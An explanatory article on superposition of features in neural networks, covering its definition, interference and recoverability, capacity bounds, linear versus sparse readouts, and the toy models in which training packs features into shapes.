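# Superposition of Features in Neural Networks and What It Means for Interpretability

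## What does it mean for features to be in superposition?

Features are in superposition when a neural network layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or an image having a curve at a certain spot. The features fit because their directions in the layer overlap, but the overlap also means that each active feature can distort the reading of others. Superposition matters to researchers in mechanistic interpretability because they try to explain trained networks by breaking them into parts a person can understand, and superposition affects what those parts are.

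### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry separately. The usual function in this literature is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The list that a layer produces for one input is its activation vector. If the list has m entries, the layer has width m, and one can picture the activation vector as an arrow in m-dimensional space. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, defines a neuron as one coordinate of a layer.

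Large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running activation vector, called the residual stream, for each one. Attention blocks copy information from one token's stream to another's. MLP blocks work on each token separately. They read the stream into a wider hidden layer of neurons, apply a nonlinearity to each neuron, and add the result back into the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a model with 50 layers, the neurons in earlier layers therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and they all communicate with later layers through the stream. This hints at superposition, though a hundred neurons per dimension need not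 mean a hundred independent features per dimension.

If we rotated the whole residual stream and adjusted every matrix that touches it to compensate, the model would behave exactly as before, so nothing makes the stream's individual coordinates special. Rotating an MLP block's hidden layer would generally change the model's behavior, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis, which is why people expected single neurons to be meaningful.

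### Features as directions

The picture behind superposition is that each feature has its own direction in activation space. When the feature is active, the network adds that direction to the activation vector, scaled by the feature's value. Early support came from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to stand for words: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if gender were an arrow one could add or subtract. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the general claim, known as the linear representation hypothesis, as

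h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where h is the activation vector, f₁ to f_d are the values of d features on the current input, and w₁ to w_d are their directions. Only this last step is linear. The features themselves can be very complicated functions of the input (nobody detects French with a weighted sum of letters).

There is less agreement on what should count as a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that most later work starts from, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and commit to none. The one they had in mind while writing was that a feature is whatever a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that claims about superposition require only the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that some concepts are represented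 as directions. They add that researchers have reported counterexamples to the strong form, that all concepts are.

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to each other. If d is larger than m, some directions must overlap, which causes interference. Levine gives a small example with five features in a plane, whose directions form a regular pentagon. The obvious way to read a feature is to project the activation vector onto its direction. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, this readout returns 1.31 for feature 1, because the neighbouring direction is 72° away and contributes its cosine, 0.31. This error is tolerable, and the three inactive features all read negative, so a ReLU would correctly set them to zero. But when features 1 and 3 are active instead, each reads 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, reads 0.62,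 so the readout picks the wrong feature.

The scheme can therefore work only if bad combinations are rare, as they are when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. Much of the information in language models seems to be sparse in this way. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that models contain information about people with only modest public profiles, including several of the paper's own authors, who presumably come up far less than once in a million tokens. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the setting as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

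### A definition with two conditions

Elhage and colleagues use the word loosely, for any representation with more features than dimensions. Prieto and colleagues give a stricter definition, which Shi and colleagues adopt for their survey. A set of features is in superposition when it meets two conditions:

- **Interference.** Every feature in the set has a direction that is not at right angles to that of at least one other feature in the set.
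- **Recoverability.** A single readout recovers the value of every feature in the set to a stated accuracy.

R² measures the readout's accuracy as the share of a feature's variance that it explains, which equals 1 − (mean squared error / variance). A perfect readout scores 1, and a readout that always guesses the feature's average scores 0. The readout must score at least 1 − ε on every feature, where ε is a fixed tolerance.

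People tend to forget that features in superposition must be recoverable. Drawing a thousand arrows in a plane stores nothing unless the values can be read back. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the problem by placing red, green and blue arrows at 120° to each other in two dimensions and representing a colour as the sum of the three arrows, each scaled by its amount. A dark red, with amounts (1/3, 0, 0), lands on the same point as a salmon pink, with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), so no readout can tell them apart. If colours that use all three ingredients are forbidden, each remaining point represents only one colour, but salmon and white are lost. Sparsity reduces the same ambiguity in a network by making the problematic combinations of features uncommon, though still possible.

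By this definition, two features could be in superposition even in a very wide layer, but the case of interest is a layer with more features than dimensions (d > m). The definition also allows for interference that is helpful, since some of the leakage between correlated features is useful information. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia, and found that the networks arranged the directions of words that tend to occur together so that "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas".

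### Polysemantic neurons are something else

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties. Polysemanticity is different from superposition, although people often use the terms as synonyms. A simple rotation is enough to produce polysemantic neurons without superposition.

A neuron can respond to more than one feature without superposition. If a layer has two neurons and two features, each feature can have its own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45° changes only the coordinate system, but the first neuron now carries (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second carries (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so both respond to both features. The two directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere with each other. Adding the neurons' values and dividing by √2 gives back exactly f₁.

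In an MLP block, the nonlinearity somewhat encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) lists ways this alignment can fail even when the layer has enough dimensions for all its features. Training may settle on a messy solution that is good enough. Sparsity makes this more likely, because mixing two features that are rarely active together rarely causes errors, so there is little pressure to separate them. Two correlated properties may also share a neuron, or the task may require mixtures. For example, a small network can compute the product of x and y from the difference between the squares of x + y and x − y. Its neurons will then respond to both numbers, even though the problem has only two dimensions and there is no superposition. Networks might also store some information in forms that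 are not directions.

If the features are merely rotated, the task is to find the rotation that gives each feature its own axis. No such rotation exists if there are more features than dimensions.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest possible example shows how superposition can help and why the readout matters. Elhage and colleagues use this example in their analysis, and Shi and colleagues work through it for features that are either on or off.

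Suppose a layer with a single dimension stores two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It represents the first as +1 and the second as −1, so the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. The ReLU readout estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). The best linear readout estimates f₁ as p + h/2 and f₂ as p − h/2. The table compares the two readouts for p = 0.05.

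| Active features | Probability | h | ReLU readout (f₁, f₂) | Best linear readout (f₁, f₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| first only | 0.0475 | +1 | 1, 0 | 0.55, −0.45 |
| second only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.45, 0.55 |
| both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |

The ReLU readout is exact in the top three rows. It fails only when both features fire, because they cancel and the activation is the same as when neither fires. This happens with probability p² and produces a squared error of 1 on each feature, so the expected total error is 2p², or 0.005.

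The alternative is to give the dimension to one feature and always report the other as absent. This gives an error of p, or 0.05, ten times as much. Sharing has the lower error when 2p² < p, that is, when p is below 1/2. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of sharing, because guessing the missing feature's average instead of zero would reduce the alternative's error to p(1 − p), or 0.0475. Sharing would then have the lower error only when p is below 1/3, but this difference hardly matters for sparse features.

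The ReLU readout achieves an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p) on each feature, which is about 0.947 here and approaches 1 as p approaches 0. Whether the pair counts as being in superposition therefore depends on the tolerance ε. It qualifies easily at ε = 0.1 but narrowly fails at ε = 0.05.

The linear readout does far worse, and sparsity does not help it. The variance of h is 2p(1 − p) and its covariance with f₁ is p(1 − p), so the squared correlation between them is one half for every p. The estimate of f₁ should be 0 at h = −1, 0 at h = 0 and 1 at h = +1, and no straight line passes through those three points. The linear readout's total error is p(1 − p), the same as keeping one feature and guessing the average of the other, so sharing the dimension gains nothing.

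Prieto and colleagues call a feature's superposition linear if some linear readout meets the tolerance and non-linear if only a more powerful readout does. The two features here are in non-linear superposition. A linear readout fitted to this layer would explain only half of a feature's variance, so a researcher who relied on it would underestimate how well the network represents that feature.

### Where the idea came from

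The mathematics is older than its use on neural networks. Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field developed in the 1990s, describes each item of data as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) applied it to word embeddings. They showed that the vector of a word with several meanings is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses, and that sparse coding can recover approximations of those sense vectors. Each recovered sense came with one of about 2,000 "discourse atoms", directions that indicate which other words tend to appear nearby. The main atoms in the vector for "tie", for instance, lie close to words about clothing and words about competition records. Elhage and colleagues know of no earlier reference to superposition in artificial networks.

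A separate line of work began from single neurons in image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. They found many neurons that seemed to detect one understandable thing, but also one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The term "superposition", as used in this literature, comes from another case they described. A neuron in a middle layer of the model detects cars by looking for windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no comparable car neuron, and the car feature is instead spread across several neurons that seem mostly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that the mixing serves a purpose, since the model already had a pure car detector and then blended it with something else. They suggested that mixing saves neurons, and that it works as long as cars and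 dogs seldom appear together.

That was an interpretation of a network whose true features nobody knew. *Toy Models of Superposition* instead trained very small networks on artificial data whose features the researchers had chosen, and showed that superposition arises in these networks when the features are sparse enough.

### Why it matters, and how sure anyone is

Superposition prevents us from understanding a layer by labelling its neurons one by one, which would work if every neuron matched one concept. Someone who labels InceptionV1's dog neurons as dog neurons misses part of what they represent, and someone who looks for a car neuron in the same layer may wrongly conclude that the layer does not represent cars. Connections between neurons are also harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that a link between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that no one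 can consider separately.

The larger worry for Elhage and colleagues is safety. They want to list all of a model's features, because a complete list would support claims such as "no deception feature is involved in this part of the model's computation." Without superposition, a list of neurons might be enough, or one could find feature directions one at a time, subtracting each before looking for the next. Superposition makes these directions overlap, so subtracting one feature also removes part of the features it overlaps with.

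All this depends on the still unproven hypothesis that large trained models are in superposition. Opinions differ on how well supported it is. Ivanitskiy and colleagues write of "ample evidence", and cite the word senses and later decompositions of language models' activations. Elhage and colleagues were more guarded about their own results. They thought superposition itself was likely to occur in real networks too, but their best validation was that the toy models' predictions agree with observations of polysemantic neurons. This is fairly weak support, because many other things can make a neuron polysemantic. Chan reports, for example, that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the language model GPT-2, only 5,203 of them captured more than half the variance in the neuron's activity. That is striking evidence that neurons are hard to describe, but they could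 be just as hard to describe if the features were perfectly separate and merely rotated relative to the neurons.

Chan guesses that superposition causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity in real models, but according to Shi and colleagues, no one has measured how much each competing explanation contributes. The case for superposition may also be stronger in some parts of a model than in others. Superposition in the residual stream, where a great many neurons must share a few thousand dimensions, is a separate claim from superposition among the MLP neurons themselves. As of 2026, researchers dispute whether real neurons represent features this way at all.

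## How many features fit in a layer, and how can they be read back?

If feature directions can overlap, the number of features that fit in a layer depends on whether we count nearly perpendicular directions, features whose values can be read back, or distinguishable states of the layer. The number of nearly perpendicular directions is enormous, and people sometimes quote it as if it were the number of usable features. The running example is a layer with m = 1,000 dimensions and d = 100,000 features.

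### Nearly perpendicular directions

Suppose we set each of a vector's m coordinates to +1/√m or −1/√m by a coin flip, so that the vector has length 1. The overlap of two such vectors (their inner product, which is the cosine of the angle between them) is then the average of m random values of ±1. It is typically about 1/√m, and large overlaps are extremely unlikely, since the probability that the overlap exceeds μ in size is at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). A set of d vectors has fewer than d²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair overlaps by more than μ is less than d² exp(−mμ²/2). If this bound is below 1, some choice of d vectors has no overlap above μ, so d can be as large as about exp(mμ²/4).

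*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses this standard calculation, which is closely related to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. The lemma shows that n points can fit into a number of dimensions proportional to log n with all distances between them nearly preserved. In 1,000 dimensions, a tolerance of 0.2 (angles between roughly 78° and 102°) allows about 22,000 directions, and a tolerance of 0.3 allows about 6 billion. Doubling the width squares the number, so 2,000 dimensions allow nearly 500 million directions at a tolerance of 0.2.

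### The least possible overlap

Random directions overlap a little, and any other arrangement must too. Shi and colleagues derive the minimum overlap from the d × d matrix G, whose entry in row i and column j is the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ.

1. Each direction has length 1, so the diagonal entries of G are all 1 and sum to d. The eigenvalues of G have the same sum.
2. The directions lie in m dimensions, so at most m eigenvalues differ from zero.
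3. The squares of m numbers that sum to d have the smallest total when the numbers are all equal to d/m. The squared eigenvalues therefore sum to at least m(d/m)² = d²/m.
4. For a symmetric matrix, the squared eigenvalues and the squared entries have the same sum. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves a total squared overlap of at least d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m.

The total covers d(d − 1) entries, and the largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the average one. This gives the Welch bound:

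largest |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))).

Arrangements that meet the bound on the total are called tight frames. A tight frame also meets the Welch bound only if all its overlaps have the same size. The regular pentagon from the previous section is a tight frame, with a total of exactly 7.5, but its worst overlap is 0.81, above the Welch bound of 0.61.

In the running example, the total squared overlap is at least 9.9 million, or 99 per feature, and the largest overlap is at least 0.031. Random directions exceed the lower bound on the total by only about 1%. They do worse on the largest overlap, which the calculation above only guarantees to be at most about 0.21.

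The Welch bound is weak when d is huge. It hardly changes as features are added, and is still 0.032 with a billion features instead of 100,000, even though the extra features require more width or more overlap. A theorem by Noga Alon, which Garg and colleagues also use, shows that m must be at least of order log d / (μ² log(1/μ)). The number of directions can therefore grow exponentially with the width, but not much faster.

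### Interference adds up

All of this concerns pairs of directions, whereas an activation vector is a sum of k of them. Projecting it onto the direction of feature i returns

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over the other active features j.

Suppose that the active features all have the value 1 and every overlap has a size of about 0.032. If all the overlaps have the same sign, the interference is 0.032k. If their signs are random, they partly cancel, and the typical size of the interference is only 0.032√k, or √(k/m). For k = 100, the interference is 3.2 with equal signs and typically 0.32 with random signs.

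Even the smaller figure can be too much, because there are so many inactive features to misread. Suppose we call a feature active when its projection exceeds 1/2. Treating the interference as normally distributed gives these figures for the running example:

| Active features (k) | Typical interference | Expected number of inactive features called active |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 20 |
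| 100 | 0.32 | 5,700 |

So this layer copes well with ten active features and badly with twenty.

These are averages over random active sets, and some sets are much worse. With random directions, the four largest overlaps of a typical feature add up to more than 1/2, so some sets of only four active features make it look active when it isn't. Spreading the directions evenly helps. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study features that are either on or off, with a readout that projects, adds a constant and applies a ReLU. If all overlaps have the size given by the Welch bound, this readout identifies every active set of up to about √m/2 features when d is much larger than m. That would be 16 features here, if such an arrangement exists at this size. For random active sets, they prove a limit of order m/log d, which is much higher in very wide layers. But its constants are conservative, and for m =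 1,000 it guarantees success at a 5% failure rate for only about three active features on average.

Finding out which features are active is also easier than reading their values. With ten active features out of 100,000, each feature has a variance of about 0.0001, while the squared interference is about 0.01. The raw projections therefore have an R² of about −99, far worse than always guessing the average, even though the threshold almost always picks out the right ten features. Other linear readouts do better, but not by much. Shi and colleagues show that for uncorrelated features of equal variance σ², no linear readout has a total squared error below (d − m)σ². The average R² is thus at most m/d, or 1% here, no matter how sparse the features are. (For two features in one dimension the same formula gives the 1/2 found earlier.)

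Elhage and colleagues accordingly described interference as requiring nonlinear filtering, which the threshold provides. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), which proposes diagnostics for trained layers, also distinguishes identifying the active features from reconstructing their values, since a linear map can be good enough to identify them even when the values it reconstructs are useless.

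### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows what different readouts can do, as well as a limit they all share. Suppose the red, green and blue arrows from the previous section, at 120° to each other in a plane, have length 1, so that each pair has an overlap of −1/2. Feature values are never negative. The table compares the raw projections, the projections after a ReLU, and a sparse readout that searches for an explanation with at most two active features.

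| True values | Projections | After ReLU | Sparse readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 1, 0.4, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The ReLU readout recovers any single feature exactly, at any strength, because all the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When two features are active, it halves their values if they are equal, and otherwise it can lose the weaker one altogether. The sparse readout recovers every pair correctly because, as with the colours, only one combination of features can produce each point once combinations of all three are ruled out.

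When all three features are equally active, their directions cancel, and the activation vector is the same as when none is active. Every readout then fails, as with dark red and salmon. These directions are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, so wide angles alone don't guarantee that sums of features can be read back.

### What one fixed linear map can read

Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, the sum of feature directions described in the previous section, from linear accessibility. Features are linearly accessible if each feature's value can also be read with a fixed weighted sum of the layer's coordinates. Elhage and colleagues had treated accessibility as following from linear representation.

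Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for a linear readout to recover every feature to within ε, for every input with at most k active features whose values lie between −1 and 1. A width of order k² log d / ε² is enough. If no overlap exceeds ε/k, any k overlaps add up to at most ε, and setting μ = ε/k in the earlier formula gives a width of 4k² ln d / ε².

They also prove that a width of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary for a fixed ε, provided that ε exceeds √5·k^(3/2)/√d. The readout directions need not equal the feature directions, so the proof has to rule out clever choices of both. It considers how strongly the readout for one feature responds to another:

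1. If the layer is too narrow, Alon's theorem implies that any sufficiently large group of features contains a pair in which one readout responds to the other feature by more than ε/k.
2. Since this holds for every such group, there must be many interfering pairs. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, gives a minimum number of them.
3. Some readout must then respond this strongly to at least 2k other features.
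4. At least k of these responses have the same sign. When those k features are active together, their interference exceeds ε.

Because readout directions can be chosen separately from feature directions, a linear map can read features whose directions are nearly parallel. Garg and colleagues construct such features by adding the same long vector to every feature direction. Reading them depends on each readout direction being nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' directions. A large overlap between two feature directions is therefore weak evidence that a network confuses the two features.

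Requiring every combination of k features to work is demanding, and the worst combinations may rarely or never occur in a network. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the active set first and then draws the directions at random. The interference then grows like √k instead of k. Without other noise, a width of (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ), which is linear in k, is enough to read all features to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

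The two results don't contradict each other, because one covers all active sets at once, while Vompa's covers a single set chosen without regard to the directions. Vompa's result seems closer to ordinary use of a network, but it assumes that the directions are unrelated to which features occur together. Training can violate that assumption in ways that help or hurt, and the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" is an example that helps.

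### Sparse optimisation

A readout can do much better if it works out the features jointly. Compressed sensing, a field that took shape around 2006 with work by Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho, studies how to do this. Its best-known method, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation vector. If the directions are suitable, it recovers every input with k active features exactly at a width of order k log(d/k).

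"Suitable" usually means that the directions satisfy the restricted isometry property, which requires the map from features to activations to roughly preserve the length of every list of values with at most 2k nonzero entries. The limit is 2k because two inputs with k active features each can differ in up to 2k places, and they would be indistinguishable if the map sent their difference to zero. Random directions have this property with high probability at the stated width. The three directions in the plane lack it for k = 2 because they sum to zero. The sparse readout above still works for pairs, but only because it is restricted to nonnegative values.

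Practical algorithms find such a solution in rounds. They start with an estimate of zero for every feature. In each round, they compute the part of the activation vector that the current estimates leave unexplained, project it onto all the feature directions, adjust the estimates, and set small ones to zero. A simple linear readout is roughly the first round. Later rounds remove interference from the strongest features.

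In the running example with k = 10, the linear readouts have a tolerance of 1/2, which is enough to tell whether a feature is on or off.

| Readout | What it must handle | Growth of width | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | every set of 10 active features | k² log d | about 18,000 is enough |
| One linear map, random directions | a given set of 10, with 95% probability | k log d | about 1,200 is enough |
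| Sparse optimisation | sets of 10, with known directions | k log(d/k) | about 180 in practice |

The last figure uses a constant of 2, which *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments with artificial features. The paper also compares the two methods for a million features, of which 100 are active. Sparse optimisation would need about 920 dimensions and a linear readout about 20,000, while a typical transformer has 4,096.

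Those two numbers are rough because both assume the unknown constants are 1. Using the experimental constant would double the 920. The 20,000 comes from the lower bound by Garg and colleagues, whose condition on ε fails here because it would require a tolerance above 2.2 for values that never exceed 1. Their result is mainly for cases where k is comparable to log d, which is about 14 for a million features.

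### Distinguishable states

A layer can carry only a limited amount of information because its coordinates have limited range and precision. If each of a layer's m coordinates lies between −R and R, and values must differ by at least s to be distinguishable, the layer can carry at most m log₂(1 + 2R/s) bits. For 1,000 coordinates between −1 and 1 with steps of 0.01, this is about 7,650 bits. With unlimited precision, the layer's width would not limit the number of states, since the digits of one real number can encode anything.

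Specifying which ten of 100,000 features are active takes about 144 bits, and specifying which hundred takes about 1,140. Limited precision is therefore not why the linear readout above fails with a hundred active features. But specifying which thousand are active takes about 8,070 bits, and no readout could recover all such patterns. When features are sparse, the number of bits needed to name k active features out of d is roughly proportional to k log(d/k), the same expression as in compressed sensing. Sparse optimisation is therefore within a constant factor of what is possible at a fixed precision.

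One could also store a list of the active features' index numbers and values, as a computer would. Vompa notes that this needs only about k numbers but is fragile, because a small error in an index number makes it refer to a different feature. A sum of directions is more robust, since a small error changes the readings only slightly, and this also makes it much easier to learn by gradient descent.

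### Can the network itself use these readouts?

A researcher can run an optimisation algorithm on an activation vector for as long as necessary, but a neuron in the next layer can only compute one weighted sum, add a constant and apply a nonlinearity. Garg and colleagues prove that for on/off features, adding a constant and applying an increasing nonlinearity don't improve the scaling. If these steps separate the active cases from the inactive ones, a threshold on the weighted sum would too. A layer could therefore contain features that a researcher can recover but that no single neuron in the next layer can reliably detect.

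Size is another obstacle, because a standard sparse optimisation algorithm keeps an estimate for every feature in each round. In the running example that means 100,000 numbers, whereas an MLP block attached to a stream of width 1,000 would typically have about 4,000 neurons. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer has only as many linear readouts as neurons, and infer that the layer must do more than extract features one at a time.

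Several layers together might still carry out something like sparse optimisation. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement such iterative algorithms, and suggests that successive layers may refine the estimates of features in the residual stream. But the proof concerns recovery problems given to the transformer as input, not a transformer decoding its own activations, and Vompa calls the link to real language models speculative. For now it seems safest to assume that the linear limits apply to what a single layer can use, and to treat any extra capacity from depth as unproven. Those limits are also looser than in the worst case, because a network can tolerate some errors and doesn't need every feature at every step.

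### Knowing the directions and finding them

Every readout so far relies on known feature directions. For a trained network we usually have only the activation vectors, and different sets of directions can fit them equally well. If W is the matrix of feature directions and f is the vector of feature values, then Wf equals (WM)(M⁻¹f) for any invertible matrix M, so the directions in WM with the values M⁻¹f explain the data just as well. To choose among these explanations, we have to prefer one in which few features are active at a time. This works only if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. If two features always appeared together with equal strength, no amount of data could distinguish their two directions from a single direction that is their sum.

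Barin-Pacela and colleagues used artificial data with known features to measure how much harder it is to recover feature values when the directions are unknown. Given the true directions, a sparse optimisation algorithm recovered values that correlated at least 0.95 with the true ones, for all sizes up to 10,000 features. When it also had to learn the directions, a thousand examples were enough for a correlation of about 0.98 for 100 features, but the correlation dropped to about 0.3 for 10,000 features. The compressed sensing width was sufficient in both cases, so the correlation dropped because the algorithm failed to find the directions.

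## When does training pack features together, and in what shapes?

A layer can store extra features in overlapping directions, but only if training produces those directions. Researchers can directly check whether training does this only in small networks with known features, and most of this work uses or modifies the toy model of Elhage and colleagues.

### The toy model

The input is a list f of d feature values. Each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network computes

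h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where h is the activation vector, with m < d entries, and f̂ is the network's reconstruction of f. Column i of the matrix W is the feature direction wᵢ. The transpose Wᵀ projects h back onto every feature direction, and b adds a constant (the bias) to each result. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance that the researchers assign to feature i.

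When p is very small, most inputs that aren't empty have only one active feature, so these inputs largely determine the result. Suppose that only feature i is active, with value 1, and ignore the bias. The network then reconstructs feature i as |wᵢ|² and every other feature j as ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ), so the loss is

Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)², summed over j ≠ i.

The first term pushes each direction towards length 1. The second penalises positive overlaps but not negative ones. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. The bias shrinks the active feature too, but longer direction vectors can make up for this.

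Without the ReLU, negative overlaps increase the loss as much as positive ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that representing more features than there are dimensions then never helps, however sparse the features are. Their linear networks, which had m dimensions, kept only the m most important features.

### Dedicated, shared and dropped features

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored the four most important as two antipodal pairs (pairs of opposite directions) and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

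To map the boundaries between these outcomes, the researchers stored two features in one dimension and varied both p and the importance I of the second feature, keeping the first at 1. They compared the trained networks with three obvious solutions. If we leave out the bias, the losses are easy to work out:

| Solution | w₁, w₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the second feature | 1, 0 | pI/3 |
| Drop the first feature | 0, 1 | p/3 |
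| Share the dimension | 1, −1 | p²(1 + I)/6 |

If the second feature is less important than the first, sharing gives a lower loss than dropping it when p is below 2I/(1 + I). This threshold is 0.67 for a feature half as important as the first, and 0.18 for one a tenth as important. At the threshold the two losses are equal, but w₂ is 0 if the feature is dropped and −1 if it shares. A tiny change in p can therefore make the best weights jump, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. The trained networks showed a similar map of dedicated, shared and dropped features.

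In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the loss for all values of w₁ and w₂ and found that some of the boundaries are less sharp, with the best weights changing smoothly. He also found another solution for two important features that are often active, in which both weights are near 1/√2 and the network outputs the average of the two features as its estimate of each. If both features are always active, this solution has a loss of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for the three solutions in the table. The advantage depends on leaving out the bias, since a network with a bias could also reach 1/12 by representing one feature and always outputting the other's average value.

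### The fraction of a dimension each feature gets

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 30 dimensions and 400 equally important features. The networks stored more features as the features became sparser, but the number stayed at almost exactly two per dimension over a wide range of sparsity.

Doubling the width only doubled the number of stored features, even though the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with width. This is because each feature is active with a fixed probability p, so storing more features means more of them are active at once.

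To see how individual features share the space, Elhage and colleagues defined the fraction of a dimension that feature i gets:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)², summed over all j, including i itself.

They call it the feature's dimensionality. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity capacity. It is 1 for a feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others, and we set it to 0 for a dropped feature. For directions of length 1, it is 1 divided by (1 + the sum of the squared overlaps with other features):

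| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Sum of squared overlaps | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | (−1)² = 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2 × (−1/2)² = 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3 × (−1/3)² = 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2 × 0.31² + 2 × (−0.81)² = 3/2 | 2/5 |

In the trained networks, the capacities clustered at these four values and at 3/8, which corresponds to eight features arranged in three dimensions as a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45°). Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel each other. The resemblance makes sense because the loss pushes feature directions apart in a similar way.

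The 30 dimensions split into perpendicular subspaces, each containing a small shape. For example, five electrons on a sphere form a triangle around the equator with one electron at each pole. Five features sharing three dimensions equally would each have a capacity of 3/5, but the networks had features at 2/3 (the triangle) and 1/2 (the pair), because the two groups don't interfere with each other. Keeping the groups small and separate also limits how much interference can add up when several features are active.

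The shapes are less regular when the features differ. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each active with probability p = 0.05, and changed how often one of them was active. The other four directions moved away from that feature as it became more frequent and closer to it as it became rarer. Once it was rare enough, the network dropped it and arranged the remaining four in two antipodal pairs.

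### Why sparse features share and dense ones don't

Scherlis and colleagues found an exact condition for sharing in a related model. Its task is to compute the sum of squares y = Σ vᵢxᵢ², where the features xᵢ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The model has only m neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features. Its average loss, with the best bias, is

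(K − 1) Σ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over all i ≠ j and K is the average of xᵢ⁴. This fourth moment, also called the kurtosis, is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for features that are usually near zero but occasionally large.

The first term measures the error from giving a feature's square the wrong weight. The second measures the error from unwanted products such as x₁x₂, which overlapping directions add to the output. Sharing helps only if K is above 3. At exactly 3, the two kinds of error count equally, and the task becomes the standard problem of approximating a matrix by one of rank m. The best solution is then to keep the m most important features and drop the rest. A higher K makes wrong weights count for more, so it is better to accept some unwanted products and get more of the weights roughly right.

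Sparsity raises K. If a feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniformly distributed around zero, K is 9/(5p), which is above 3 whenever p is below 0.6.

Scherlis and colleagues also explain the condition in terms of diminishing returns. The gain from giving feature i slightly more capacity is

2[(K − 1)vᵢ / ((K − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]².

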